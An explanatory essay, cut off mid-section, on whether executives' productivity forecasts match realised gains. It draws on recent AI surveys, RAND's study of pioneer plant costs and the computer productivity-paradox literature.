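# Do executives' expectations predict the productivity gains that new technologies deliver?

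## What executives are asked and how an answer can be checked

Executives' productivity expectations are their estimates of how much a new technology will raise the output a firm gets from its workers. Central banks, universities and consultancies survey chief executives and finance directors and publish the average estimate, which journalists, investors and governments then quote as a forecast. Managers have made such estimates about computers, automated factories, enterprise software, cloud services and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Their accuracy matters because there is often little other evidence early in a technology's life.

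Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, with the same questions for all of them (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). On average, the executives said that AI had raised their firms' productivity by 0.29% over the past three years and would raise it by 1.4% over the next three. Fortune (2026) reported the second figure as the executives' forecast. What evidence at the end of 2028 would show that the forecast was right?

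The 1.4% average is approximate because executives chose one of five answers instead of giving a figure. The options for AI's effect on the "volume of sales per employee" ran from a large fall (more than 5%) through no change to a large rise (more than 5%). The researchers then counted every large effect as 7.5% and every small one as 2.5%. About 60% of firms expected no effect, 25% a small rise and 12% a large one. The 12% contribute 0.12 × 7.5 = 0.9 points, well over half the total, but their answers don't show whether they expected 6% or 20%. If the researchers had counted a large rise as 10%, the average would have been about 1.7%.

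There is still a good argument for asking executives, because knowledge of what AI will do is spread across thousands of workplaces. Yotzov and colleagues point out that no forecaster has all of it, while an executive has reason to know one part well. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) ran a similar survey of American finance executives and were more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they wrote that respondents may read a question in different ways or answer out of optimism, and that firms find it hard to forecast more than a year ahead even in normal times.

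### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by the labour that went into it, counted in workers or in hours. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, or because the firm gets more out of the workers and equipment it already has. Economists separate these with a production function, a formula that links output to inputs. The version that Baslandze and colleagues use, a standard one known as Cobb–Douglas, leads to

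ln(Y/L) = ln A + α ln(K/L)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (buildings, machines and the software a firm owns) and ln is the natural logarithm. The number α is the weight of capital in production, often about 0.3. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: growth in A is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

Suppose each worker in a workshop produces £100,000 of goods a year. The workshop buys machines that raise capital per worker by 10% and reorganises the work so that A rises by 2%. With α at 0.3, the machines add 0.3 × ln 1.10 = 0.0286 to the log of output per worker, and the reorganisation adds ln 1.02 = 0.0198. The sum is 0.0484, so output per worker rises by about 5%, to roughly £105,000. Nearly three fifths of the rise came from machines that the workshop had to pay for. A manager who reports a gain of 5% and an economist who reports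 2% would both be right, because the manager is measuring output per worker and the economist is measuring A.

Surveys mostly ask about sales per employee, a crude measure that can rise without any gain in efficiency. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of £20 million, or £200,000 each. If it raises its prices by 5% and keeps its customers, the figure rises to £210,000 with no increase in output. The word "volume" in the four-country question is meant to exclude price rises, but executives have to make that adjustment themselves, probably by rough estimate. If the firm instead pays a contractor £1 million a year to do the work of 20 employees, sales per employee rise by 25% to £250,000, though the same work is still being done by people on another company's payroll. If it dismisses ten people and the other 90 work longer hours to fill the orders, sales per employee rise by 11%, but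 output per hour may not have changed.

The contractor case is directly relevant to AI, because firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues put more than half of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, which mostly count as running costs and so add nothing to K. The researchers also had to use revenue for Y, so the A in their calculation mixes real efficiency with changes in prices and in what firms buy from outside suppliers. They acknowledge this and call it "revenue-based TFP". The mixing matters because about 85% of the AI gain they calculate comes from A and only about 15% from capital per worker. Revenue can also understate efficiency gains, since a firm that becomes more efficient and passes the whole saving on to its customers in lower prices may see no rise in sales per employee.

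### Expected, perceived, implied and measured gains

Four different quantities go by the name of "productivity gain" in this literature.

- A stated expectation is the gain an executive says a technology will bring over a given period.
- A perceived gain is the gain an executive says has already happened.
- An implied gain is one that researchers calculate from an executive's separate answers on revenue and employment. If AI raised revenue by 3% and cut employment by 1%, the implied gain is about 4%.
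- A measured gain is one that researchers estimate from accounts, official records or an experiment, and not from an executive's judgment.

Executives' direct estimates of productivity gains can differ widely from the gains implied by their own answers about revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives, who put the AI gain in output per worker at 1.8% for 2025, but their revenue and employment answers for that year imply 0.6%. For 2026 they expected 3.0%, while their revenue and employment forecasts imply 1.8%.

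For one set of firms and one period, the whole distance between forecast and fact splits into three gaps:

expected − measured = (expected − perceived) + (perceived − implied) + (implied − measured)

The expected gain minus the perceived gain is the shortfall that executives themselves see. The perceived gain minus the implied gain, 1.2 points in the 2025 answers, measures how far executives' direct answers about productivity differ from what their revenue and employment answers imply. Baslandze and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to revenue that arrives late and to better quality that sales do not yet reflect. That is plausible, but optimism in the direct answers would produce the same gap. The implied gain minus the measured gain depends on whether the revenue and employment answers match the company's books, and on whether the executive has credited the technology with the right share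 of the change.

A survey that compares executives' expected gains with their perceived gains measures only the difference between the two. A finance director might expect 5% from a new system and report three years later that it delivered 5%, even though the firm's accounts show no gain. The survey would count this as a perfect forecast. The director may well have argued for the purchase, and so be judging their own decision. However many firms take part, the comparison doesn't include measured productivity. The 1.4% and 0.29% figures in the four-country survey can't be compared even in this way, because they cover different years. They show that executives expect AI's effect to speed up, but not whether it will.

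Journalists and researchers sometimes describe executives' answers as measurements. The trade publication People Matters headlined its article on the four-country survey *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*, although the researchers had asked executives for their impressions and nobody had measured AI's effect. In the abstract of their March 2026 version, Baslandze and colleagues contrasted perceived gains with "measured productivity gains", but the latter were figures implied by the executives' own answers.

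### What it means to predict

Executives' expectations can be right about whether productivity will rise or fall, the average size of the change, how firms will rank, or when the change will happen. A forecast that is right about one of these may be wrong about the others.

The direction of the change is the easiest thing to forecast correctly. Executives who expect a rise are right if the technology raises productivity even slightly. Firms seldom buy a system that they expect to make them less productive, so nearly all executives forecast a rise, and being right about direction is only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

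Governments and central banks need forecasts of the average gain to be accurate because they want to add up the gains across firms. If a thousand firms expect a 3% gain on average and get 3% on average, the forecast is accurate for this purpose even if most of the firms were wrong, because their errors cancel. This match between average forecasts and average outcomes is called calibration.

An investor choosing between companies, or a researcher asking which industries will benefit, cares more about how firms or industries rank. For them, it is enough that the firms expecting the largest gains get the largest gains.

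Timing matters because each survey question covers a set period. The finance executives perceived a gain of 1.8% for 2025, and their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026 implied the same gain. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the benefit is real and shows up in sales a year later. That would fit the productivity paradox, in which heavy spending on a technology brings no visible rise in measured productivity, but the 2026 figure is itself an expectation. A forecast can also look worse than it is before its period ends. British executives in the four-country survey reported a gain of 0.29% and expected 1.9% over the following three years. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) cites a Bank of England report from November 2026, in which firms in the same panel put the past three years' gain at around 0.5%. The perceived gain has therefore grown by about 0.2 points in about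 a year, while steady progress to 1.9% would need 0.6 points a year. Either the expectation was too high or the executives thought most of the gain would come in 2027 and 2028. The question covered the three years together, so their answers do not show which.

### The calibration regression

Researchers can test size and ranking together by fitting a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes, one pair for each firm:

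realized = a + b × expected + error

The intercept a is the average gain for firms that expected no gain. The slope b is how much more a firm gained, on average, for each extra percentage point that it expected. The error is the difference between a firm's actual gain and the gain the line predicts for it. Forecasts are well calibrated when a is 0 and b is 1. If b is 1 and a is −2, firms gain two points less than they expected, on average, whatever they expected. If b is 0, firms that expected large gains did no better, on average, than firms that expected small ones.

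Five invented firms show how the ranking can be right and the size wrong.

| Firm | Expected gain (%) | Realized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | 1.4 |
| E | 5 | 1.7 |
| Average | 3 | 0.9 |

The expectations rank the firms in the correct order, from A up to E, so they would have identified the best firm. The average gain is less than a third of what the firms expected, so adding up the expectations to forecast the gain in national output would have overstated it by a factor of more than three. Fitting the line gives a = −0.3 and b = 0.4, so the predicted gain for a firm that expects 4% is −0.3 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.3%. If a and b stayed the same from one technology to the next, the same formula could correct a new survey, but checking whether they do requires historical evidence.

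Yotzov and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on their panels, though for ordinary business forecasts and not for AI. They compared firms' forecasts of their sales growth over the coming year with the growth the same firms reported a year later. Across about 36,000 pairs in one of their charts the slope is 0.49, and for employment it is 0.47. A firm that expected ten points more sales growth than another therefore ended up with about five points more on average. The researchers call the forecasts accurate and treat this as a reason for confidence in the AI answers. That seems generous, because the forecasts clearly carry information but only about half of the expected difference between firms appeared in the results. Some shrinkage is normal, since any noise in the forecasts lowers the slope below 1 even if they are right on average, and the same would hold for AI answers given in five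 broad bands.

A regression of perceived gains on expected gains tests executives' expectations against their own later opinions. Testing expectations against the firm's results requires measured gains. Sales growth is easier to check because a finance director can look it up, whereas company accounts don't record the productivity that AI added.

### Attribution, and following the same firms

The gain from a technology is the difference between a firm's productivity with it and what its productivity would have been over the same period without it. Nobody observes the second figure. If sales per employee rise by 4% in the year after a firm installs a new system, and by 3% at similar firms that did not install it, 1% is a better estimate of the gain than 4%.

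Similar firms are hard to find. In the British data of Yotzov and colleagues, larger firms, more productive firms and firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI. AI may have caused the faster growth, or well-run firms may both grow faster and try new tools sooner. Causes are also hard to separate for whole economies. American productivity growth has picked up, as executives hoped, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI.

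Baslandze and colleagues count asking executives directly for the effect of AI as a strength of their survey. But to answer, a finance director still has to imagine the firm without AI, hold everything else fixed and subtract. Baslandze and colleagues could write that calculation down for capital. For example, a firm that owned £10 million of capital and put £200,000 into AI hardware has about 2% more capital than it would have had. Productivity has no similarly simple calculation, so two directors with identical firms could give quite different answers in good faith.

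A panel, meaning a survey that returns to the same firms, lets researchers compare each firm's forecast with its own outcome. Suppose they instead ask 1,000 firms in 2025 what gain they expect and a different 1,000 in 2028 what gain they got, and both averages come to 2%. Every firm may have been exactly right, or half may have expected 4% and gained nothing while the other half expected nothing and gained 4%. Researchers could not tell these cases apart from the averages, and without an outcome for each forecast they could not fit the regression or check the ranking. The second sample may also contain different kinds of firm. But panels lose respondents when firms close or finance directors change jobs, and the firms that vanish are unlikely to be the ones whose plans worked out.

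Data for a proper test of executives' AI forecasts are accumulating in Britain. Yotzov and colleagues have already matched the British panel's answers on sales and employment to company accounts, and they plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. The forecasts made in the winter of 2025–26 cover the three years to the winter of 2028–29, so a full check must wait until the accounts for the final year come out.

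## Early computers and factory automation, 1950s to 1980s

No survey from the 1950s to the 1980s appears to have recorded the productivity gains executives expected from a technology and then measured the results at the same firms. The surviving forecasts come mostly from conference speakers, consultants and engineers. The engineers' forecasts are the most useful because companies wrote them down before building anything and could later compare them with actual costs.

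### Clerks, then managers

General Electric installed the first computer in American industry in 1954, at its Louisville plant. Managers who bought such machines mainly expected to save on clerks. Dean (1956), in *Electronics in the Office*, wrote that top managers were interested because the number of clerical workers had almost doubled in fifteen years, to about one in eight of the labour force. *Computers as Tools for Management*, another early paper, also traced business interest in computers to the promise of great savings in data processing.

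This expectation seems to have been broadly right. *Unlocking the Computer's Profit Potential* (1968), a McKinsey & Company study of 36 large companies in 13 industries, found that 30 of them had moved all or nearly all of their routine accounting and administration onto computers. McKinsey judged that the computer had more than paid its way as a "super-clerk", but put no total on the savings. It said these benefits had been fairly easy to forecast because a firm could count the clerks whose jobs would go, and because one executive, often the controller (head of accounting), was in charge of both building and running the system.

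Forecasts about management itself were much less accurate. The historian Thomas Haigh has traced them to the "systems men", staff specialists in office procedures who wanted a larger role in their companies. From 1959 they promoted the management information system, a single computer system that would give every manager all the information they needed and use mathematical models to show how each decision would affect profits. In 1961 John Haslett, who ran procedures at the oil company Shell, announced that the company was "on the threshold of a totally integrated management information system". But firms could not build such systems in the 1960s, and by the end of the decade some promoters were publicly backing away from the idea.

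Technical limits were part of the reason. A powerful computer of the 1950s could hold a simple program, some totals and one record at a time, and even a slight change to a program could be a major job. The promoters' best evidence was SABRE, the reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines, which let travel agents look up free seats directly. Haigh notes that reservation clerks needed information accurate to the minute and senior managers mostly did not. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that a machine suited to reservations would also suit senior management, and they stood to gain status if companies believed them.

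### McKinsey's reviews of 1963 and 1968

McKinsey's *Getting the Most Out of Your Computer* (1963) reported that no company had come near to exhausting the computer's potential. Spending on computers then grew quickly, from 3.3% of what American business spent on new plant and equipment in 1963 to 6.3% in 1967. For every $100 it spent on hardware, the typical company in the 1968 study spent another $187 on staff.

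McKinsey concluded in 1968 that technology was advancing faster than expected while the economic payoff from new applications was fading. One company president complained, "I can't show a dollar saved to date from our last three applications". The study doesn't show what share of companies earned a return, because McKinsey only ranked the 36 companies by performance and called the upper half "more successful" and the lower half "less successful". The consultants thought any absolute standard would be arbitrary.

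Many firms also made no forecast that anyone could check. At one company, the computer department requested approval for three projects that would have taken 80% of its development time, but gave no specific cost or benefit estimates for any of them. Fourteen of the 36 companies had no overall plan for their computer applications, and ten set few or no short-term targets for individual projects.

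When a company did report a gain, the figure was usually its managers' opinion. A maker of heavy construction equipment had spent 12 years building systems for production planning and stock control. Its managers credited computers with cutting delivery times by three to five months and direct labour by 2%, which was worth about $2 million a year, or 5% of profit before tax. The consultants admitted that it was "well-nigh impossible" to know where companies like this would have been without their computers.

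McKinsey blamed the disappointing payoff on top managers who had left the choice of projects to technical staff. It argued that these specialists could judge whether a system would work, but not whether a sales department would use it or a factory would change its routines to suit it. The examples in the study support this, although McKinsey sold advice to top managers and so had an interest in finding that their involvement was crucial. Its estimate of the computer's unrealised potential is based on the firm's judgment rather than on measured outcomes.

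### RAND's test of engineers' forecasts

A much stricter test came from a study of chemical, oil and minerals plants, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began in 1978 for the US Department of Energy. The department wanted to know how far to trust cost estimates for plants that would make fuel from coal and shale. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) uses the records of 44 plants from 34 companies. The plants were all in the United States or Canada and had cost a total of $7.5 billion in 1980 prices. Most used some technology that nobody had used commercially before.

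The forecasts were engineering estimates of what each plant would cost to build. Companies revise such estimates as a project moves from the laboratory to construction, so the researchers had 106 estimates for 40 plants. They divided each estimate by the plant's actual cost, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change the plant's size or products.

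| When engineers made the estimate | Margin of error usually assumed | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 49% | 7 |
| Before the first full financial review | ±30% | 62% | 18 |
| At the first full financial review | ±20% | 78% | 30 |
| With engineering design at least 30% complete | ±10% | 83% | 27 |
| With design almost complete | ±5% | 93% | 24 |

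At every stage, the estimates were too low on average by more than the assumed margin. If they had been uncertain but unbiased, the averages would all have been close to 100%. Companies often blamed inflation, regulation and bad luck, but Merrow and colleagues found that these outside causes together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

Most of the rest came from what the engineers did not yet know. An estimator can't price equipment before anyone knows the plant needs it. As the design of a new process advances, engineers find that they need an extra unit to remove impurities, a costlier metal to resist corrosion, or more storage to cover breakdowns. Such discoveries nearly always add to the cost, so estimates made with less knowledge tend to be too low as well as less certain. Early estimates also tended to assume a hypothetical site, which was cheaper than a real one.

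The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the ratio of estimated to actual cost:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137S + 0.00111C − kD

N is the percentage of the estimated cost to be spent on technology unproven in commercial use. I is a rating from 0 to 5 of the trouble impurities caused during development. S is the number of linked steps in the process, and C is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land, that the estimate included. D measures how poorly defined the project was, from 2 (a known site and finished engineering) to 8 (neither). The multiplier k is 0.04011 if the process had already run at or near commercial scale and 0.06361 if it was still in research and development.

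Two invented plants each have five steps and a cost estimate that includes one of the three items (C = 33). The first uses only proven technology, has had no trouble with impurities and is fairly well defined (D = 3). Its predicted ratio is 0.98, so a plant estimated at $100 million should cost about $102 million. The second has half its cost in unproven technology, an impurity rating of 4, a process still in the laboratory and a poorly defined project (D = 6). Its predicted ratio is 0.49, so with the same estimate it should cost about $205 million. Poor definition accounts for just over half of the difference between the two ratios.

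The equation explained 83% of the variation in the ratio. That figure probably overstates the equation's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the plants they had used to fit it, and several estimates for one plant aren't independent evidence. Company engineers also rated the impurity problems after the plants were running, when they knew how the projects had turned out. Still, N, S and D could be measured before a company had committed most of the money. Merrow and colleagues offered the equation as a way to correct new estimates, and advised firms to fit a version to their own past projects.

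The way firms chose projects may have added to the bias. Firms screened projects using early cost estimates, and a high estimate could keep a project in the laboratory while designers looked for a cheaper design. Projects whose costs engineers had underestimated were therefore more likely to be built, and the sample included only finished plants. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, in which the options people choose tend to disappoint because people are more likely to choose options they have overvalued.

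### Output against design capacity

Companies' financial plans usually assumed that a new plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. Merrow and colleagues examined production records for 43 plants from months 7 to 12 after start-up, when the early faults should have been fixed. Average output was 72% of design capacity, and 22 of the plants fell short of 85%. Nearly a quarter produced half of design capacity or less. The researchers thought waiting was unlikely to help, because a plant that still ran badly after a year needed expensive rebuilding.

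The nine plants with no commercially unproven steps averaged 94%, and the others averaged 66%. In the study's equation, each unproven step lowered output by nearly 10 percentage points, regardless of its cost. The steps in these plants are linked, so the failure of one can stop the whole line. Output was also higher where engineers knew from earlier plants, rather than only from theory, how much material and energy would flow through each step. Plants that handled mainly solids produced about 18 points less than similar plants that handled liquids or gases, and trouble with waste during development lowered output further. These four features explained 90% of the variation, again on the plants used to fit the equation. Plant size and the number of proven steps made no difference.

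Errors in estimated cost and output multiply. Suppose a company approved a plant on an estimate of 78% of its final cost, and the plant ran at 72% of capacity instead of the expected 90%. The plant cost 1.28 times as much as planned and produced 80% of the planned output, so the capital cost per unit of output was 1.6 times what the company had planned.

This study compares forecast and actual costs for the same plants. Its evidence on output is slightly weaker, because it compares production with design capacity rather than with each firm's own written forecast. It doesn't cover labour productivity, and the forecasts came from engineers, not executives, although executives approved the projects based on those figures. An earlier RAND review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), suggests that the pattern isn't limited to chemicals. It found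 that poor project definition and the degree of innovation were among the main sources of error in every type of system it examined.

### Flexible manufacturing systems and robots

By the 1980s manufacturers were buying computer-controlled equipment for the factory floor. A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, joined by automatic handling equipment, that can switch from one part to another with little resetting. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* covered 253 factories that used these systems and reported rapid exponential growth in Japan, the United States and Western Europe, but not in Eastern Europe. Based on this growth, the paper forecast that the "factory of the future" would soon be widespread. This was a forecast of how many firms would adopt the technology, not of how much they would gain from it.

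American manufacturers worried that Japan was gaining more. Kemelhor joined a study mission to Japan with members from Ford, Hewlett-Packard and other companies, and reported that Japanese manufacturers were clearly ahead in quality, reliability and delivery times. Kemelhor attributed this partly to Japanese culture.

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School put more weight on management. In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), he compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The equipment was similar, with about seven machines in an average American system and six in a Japanese one. The American systems made an average of 10 different parts each and the Japanese systems 93. For every new part the Americans introduced in a year, the Japanese introduced 22. Over two shifts a day, the American machines were in use 52% of the time and the Japanese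 machines 84%.

American managers were using flexible machines to make large runs of a few parts, which older, cheaper equipment could do. Jaikumar judged that many of the American systems performed worse than the conventional equipment they had replaced. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce in the Japanese companies, compared with 8% in the American ones, and the Japanese companies had trained everyone to use the computer-controlled machines.

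If similar machines give such different results, a forecast based on the machine's specifications will be wrong for many buyers. The features in RAND's equations describe the technology and the state of the project, and would not have distinguished the American systems from the Japanese ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of factories made different parts for different customers, and heavy use of a machine does not guarantee a profit. Jaikumar also compared how firms used their systems, but not what their managers had expected when they bought them.

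*Robots in British industry: expectations and experience* (Northcott, 1986) is the closest British work on robots. The Policy Studies Institute, a London research body, carried out the study for the British Robotics Association. Studying firms that already have robots is a good way to learn whether they are satisfied, but it is a weaker test of forecasts. Managers who have used robots for some years may misremember what they expected, and such studies can easily miss firms that decided against robots or gave them up.

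## The productivity paradox, 1987 to the 2000s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Solow was contrasting a technological revolution that everyone felt they had lived through with a slowdown in productivity growth everywhere, including Japan, in a passage that Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*

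The remark compared a general impression with national statistics, so it did not test any executive's forecast. But it prompted two decades of research into how much and how soon firms gained from information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment.

### The figures behind the remark

Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, gives the American figures. Labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, a rate that doubles it in 24 years. After 1973 it grew by 1.1% a year, which doubles it in 63 years. TFP growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%. Meanwhile, information-handling machines rose from 22% of business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34% in 1997, while industrial machinery fell from 26% to 22%.

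Stephen Roach of the investment bank Morgan Stanley calculated that output per production worker rose by 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%. This suggested that the problem lay in offices. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, pointed out a flaw in the comparison. If a firm buys scheduling software and replaces two truck drivers with one clerk, it becomes more productive, but its output per information worker falls because it has more information workers and the same output.

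Computers were also too small a part of the economy to have much effect on national figures. Brynjolfsson estimated that the country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If that stock earned 20% a year, output would be 2% higher than without it. Companies had taken about 30 years to build up the stock, so it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

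Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, reached a similar answer by growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its share of national income. In the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 1.4% of national income, so it added 0.17 × 1.4 = 0.24 percentage points a year to output growth. They had concluded in 1994 that there was no puzzle, only unrealistic expectations. Their method assumes that computers earn the same net return as other equipment, which is the point in dispute. But Triplett reports that even when they assumed much higher returns, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

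Brynjolfsson put the IT equipment of an average white-collar worker at about $10,000. A 20% return on that equipment would add $2,000 a year to the output of someone who cost about $100,000 to employ. Managers who expected computers alone to produce a gain worth 10% of that employment cost were expecting the equipment to earn back its full price every year.

None of this explains why labour productivity growth slowed. The economist Zvi Griliches called the slowdown a problem, "but not a computer problem". Growth had fallen by 1.8 percentage points, far more than computers could plausibly have added or taken away.

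### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson reviewed research from 30 journals and sorted the proposed explanations of the paradox into four groups. The groups imply different results for the firms that buy IT and for the economy as a whole.

| Explanation | What a firm that buys IT gains | What national statistics show |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | A real gain, partly missing from its accounts | Only part of the gain |
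| Lags | Little at first, more later | Little at first, more later |
| Redistribution | A gain at its rivals' expense | No gain |
| Mismanagement | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for most of the gap between what people expected of IT and its apparent performance. Managers said they bought IT for better quality, more variety and faster service, which statisticians find hard to measure. A clothing maker that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes has higher costs per shirt, but statisticians rarely count the extra choice as output. Cash machines save bank customers time, but can lower a bank's recorded output because people write fewer cheques. When the economists Martin Baily and Robert Gordon corrected some official methods for finance, insurance and real estate, they added 2.3% a year to the sector's measured productivity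 growth between 1973 and 1987.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown, though, only if the errors grew. Brynjolfsson noted that errors of similar size before and after a firm buys computers need not hide the gain. Some analysts also doubted that quality had improved, since by many measures service had become worse. When productivity growth picked up after 1995, the increase appeared in the official statistics. Statisticians had improved their price indexes in the meantime, but Oliner and Sichel adjusted the earlier years to match and still found a large rise. Mismeasurement probably hid some of the gain from computers, but it cannot be the main reason economists saw none before 1995.

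### What firms gained from computers

The earliest studies of businesses fitted the mismanagement explanation. Gary Loveman examined 60 business units and found that IT added almost nothing to output over five years. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar spent on IT in American manufacturing brought in only about 80 cents. Both studies depended on price indexes that may have missed improvements in quality, and Loveman's sample was small.

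Larger samples produced different results. In work published in 1995 and 1996, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt fitted production functions to data on about 350 large American firms for 1988 to 1992 and estimated that computers raised output by more than they cost. But they compared firms that had many computers with firms that had few, and well-run firms may simply buy more computers.

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) dealt with part of this problem by asking whether firms that added computers faster also raised their productivity faster. They used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Their April 2000 draft, which used about 600 firms, gives the method and estimates in more detail.

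A market research company had interviewed IT managers at about 25,000 sites and valued the machines it found there. Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined these records with company accounts, so the gains they estimated are measured gains. They first calculated each firm's TFP growth, counting only labour and ordinary capital as inputs and leaving computers out. Output here is value added, which is sales minus the cost of what a firm buys from suppliers. They then fitted a line relating this TFP growth to the growth of the firm's computer capital:

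TFP growth = λ + β × computer growth + error

The slope β is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1%. Computers accounted for about 1% of these firms' value added, so a β of 0.01 means that an extra dollar spent on owning computers brought in about a dollar of output, which is a normal return. A β of 0.03 would mean about three dollars.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt repeated the calculation for changes over periods of one to seven years. The draft gives these estimates of β.

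| Length of period | β | β after allowing for year and industry | Number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.003 | 3,936 |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.002 | 3,364 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | −0.004 | 2,775 |
| 4 years | 0.023 | 0.012 | 2,190 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1,606 |
| 6 years | 0.024 | 0.019 | 1,020 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.022 | 488 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers brought a normal return or less over one year. In their draft, computers brought two to three times as much as they cost over four years or longer, and in the published version up to five times as much. They also calculated in the draft that computers had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to the output growth of the firms they studied.

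The higher estimates are also less certain. The seven-year figure of 0.028 has a standard error of 0.015, so the true value could easily be half or twice as large. The researchers also tried to remove reverse causation, in which a good year leads a firm to buy computers, by using only the part of computer investment they could predict from outside conditions, such as energy prices, and from the type of equipment a firm already had. With this method, β was 0.020 over one year, 0.034 over three, 0.019 over five and 0.036 over seven. These estimates are still above a normal return, but the steady increase over longer periods mostly disappears. The evidence that computers earned more than they cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that returns multiplied over time.

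Random error in the computer records could explain some of the climb, because it distorts one-year changes more than seven-year changes. Uncounted costs explain more of it. A study of typical installations put lifetime spending on software and support staff at up to five times the price of the hardware. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt allowed for these costs, their estimate of the output from an extra dollar of computer spending fell to $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run.

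Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the rest mainly to reorganisation. A firm can install computers in months but may need years to change its procedures, retrain staff and alter how it deals with suppliers. In one case they cite, a wholesaler installed a computerised stock system and then restructured the way it handled goods. Its TFP rose by more than 9% a quarter. Stock of each item fell sharply, but total stock barely changed because the firm began to carry more products, so total stock alone would not have shown the improvement. The study did not measure reorganisation. They inferred it from the size and timing of the returns, although they argue in *Beyond Computation* that case studies and other firm-level data support the same view.

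If they are right, part of the apparent return on computers is a return on years of other work. An executive who compares a system's price with its expected benefit leaves out most of the cost, and one who buys the system without doing the other work should not expect the return.

A firm can raise its own output by taking customers from its rivals, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt could not separate this from a real gain. They argued that if firms were spending heavily just to take business from each other, total corporate profits should have fallen, but they had not. Technology can also benefit customers without raising firms' earnings, as when two banks install cash machines at the same time.

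The researchers came close to testing managers' expectations directly. They surveyed IT managers at about half of the firms and asked how important each of nine benefits, such as lower costs or better customer service, had been in their decision to invest. They had also measured output for the same firms. But they used the answers only to help predict which firms would buy computers, not to check whether the benefits arrived. The survey also recorded importance on a ten-point scale, which did not measure how large a gain each manager expected.

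### The acceleration after 1995

National productivity growth finally rose in the second half of the 1990s. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) gives the most complete breakdown, covering American business outside farming. Each row below the first shows how many percentage points one source contributed to growth.

| Source of growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
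|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth (% a year) | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| TFP growth in industries that make IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TFP growth in other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Everything else, such as other equipment and workers' skills | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Growth rose by 1.04 points after 1995, and the combined contribution of using and making IT rose by 1.10 points. In 2000, using earlier data, Oliner and Sichel had attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to IT. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also found a growing contribution from computer hardware. They estimated it at 0.36 points a year for 1996 to 1998, about three fifths of Oliner and Sichel's figure. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate was lower because they used a broader definition of output that included housing and assumed that new computers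 take a year to become useful.

Robert Gordon disagreed about who had gained, arguing in 1999 that computer manufacturers accounted for the whole acceleration in productivity after allowing for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. By his estimate, productivity growth had not sped up in the rest of the economy, even though firms there had bought computers rapidly. After revisions to the national accounts, Gordon put the underlying acceleration at about 0.5 percentage points and the computer makers' part at about 0.3, which left room for some gains elsewhere.

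Oliner and Sichel agreed with Gordon's figure for computer makers but disagreed with him about the rest of the economy. Growth accounting can't settle that dispute, since it calculates the contribution from using IT by assuming that computers earn a normal return. Stiroh's 1998 study of industries gives Gordon some support. According to Triplett, Stiroh found that industries that used computers more intensively had higher labour productivity but not higher TFP. Their workers produced more because they had more equipment.

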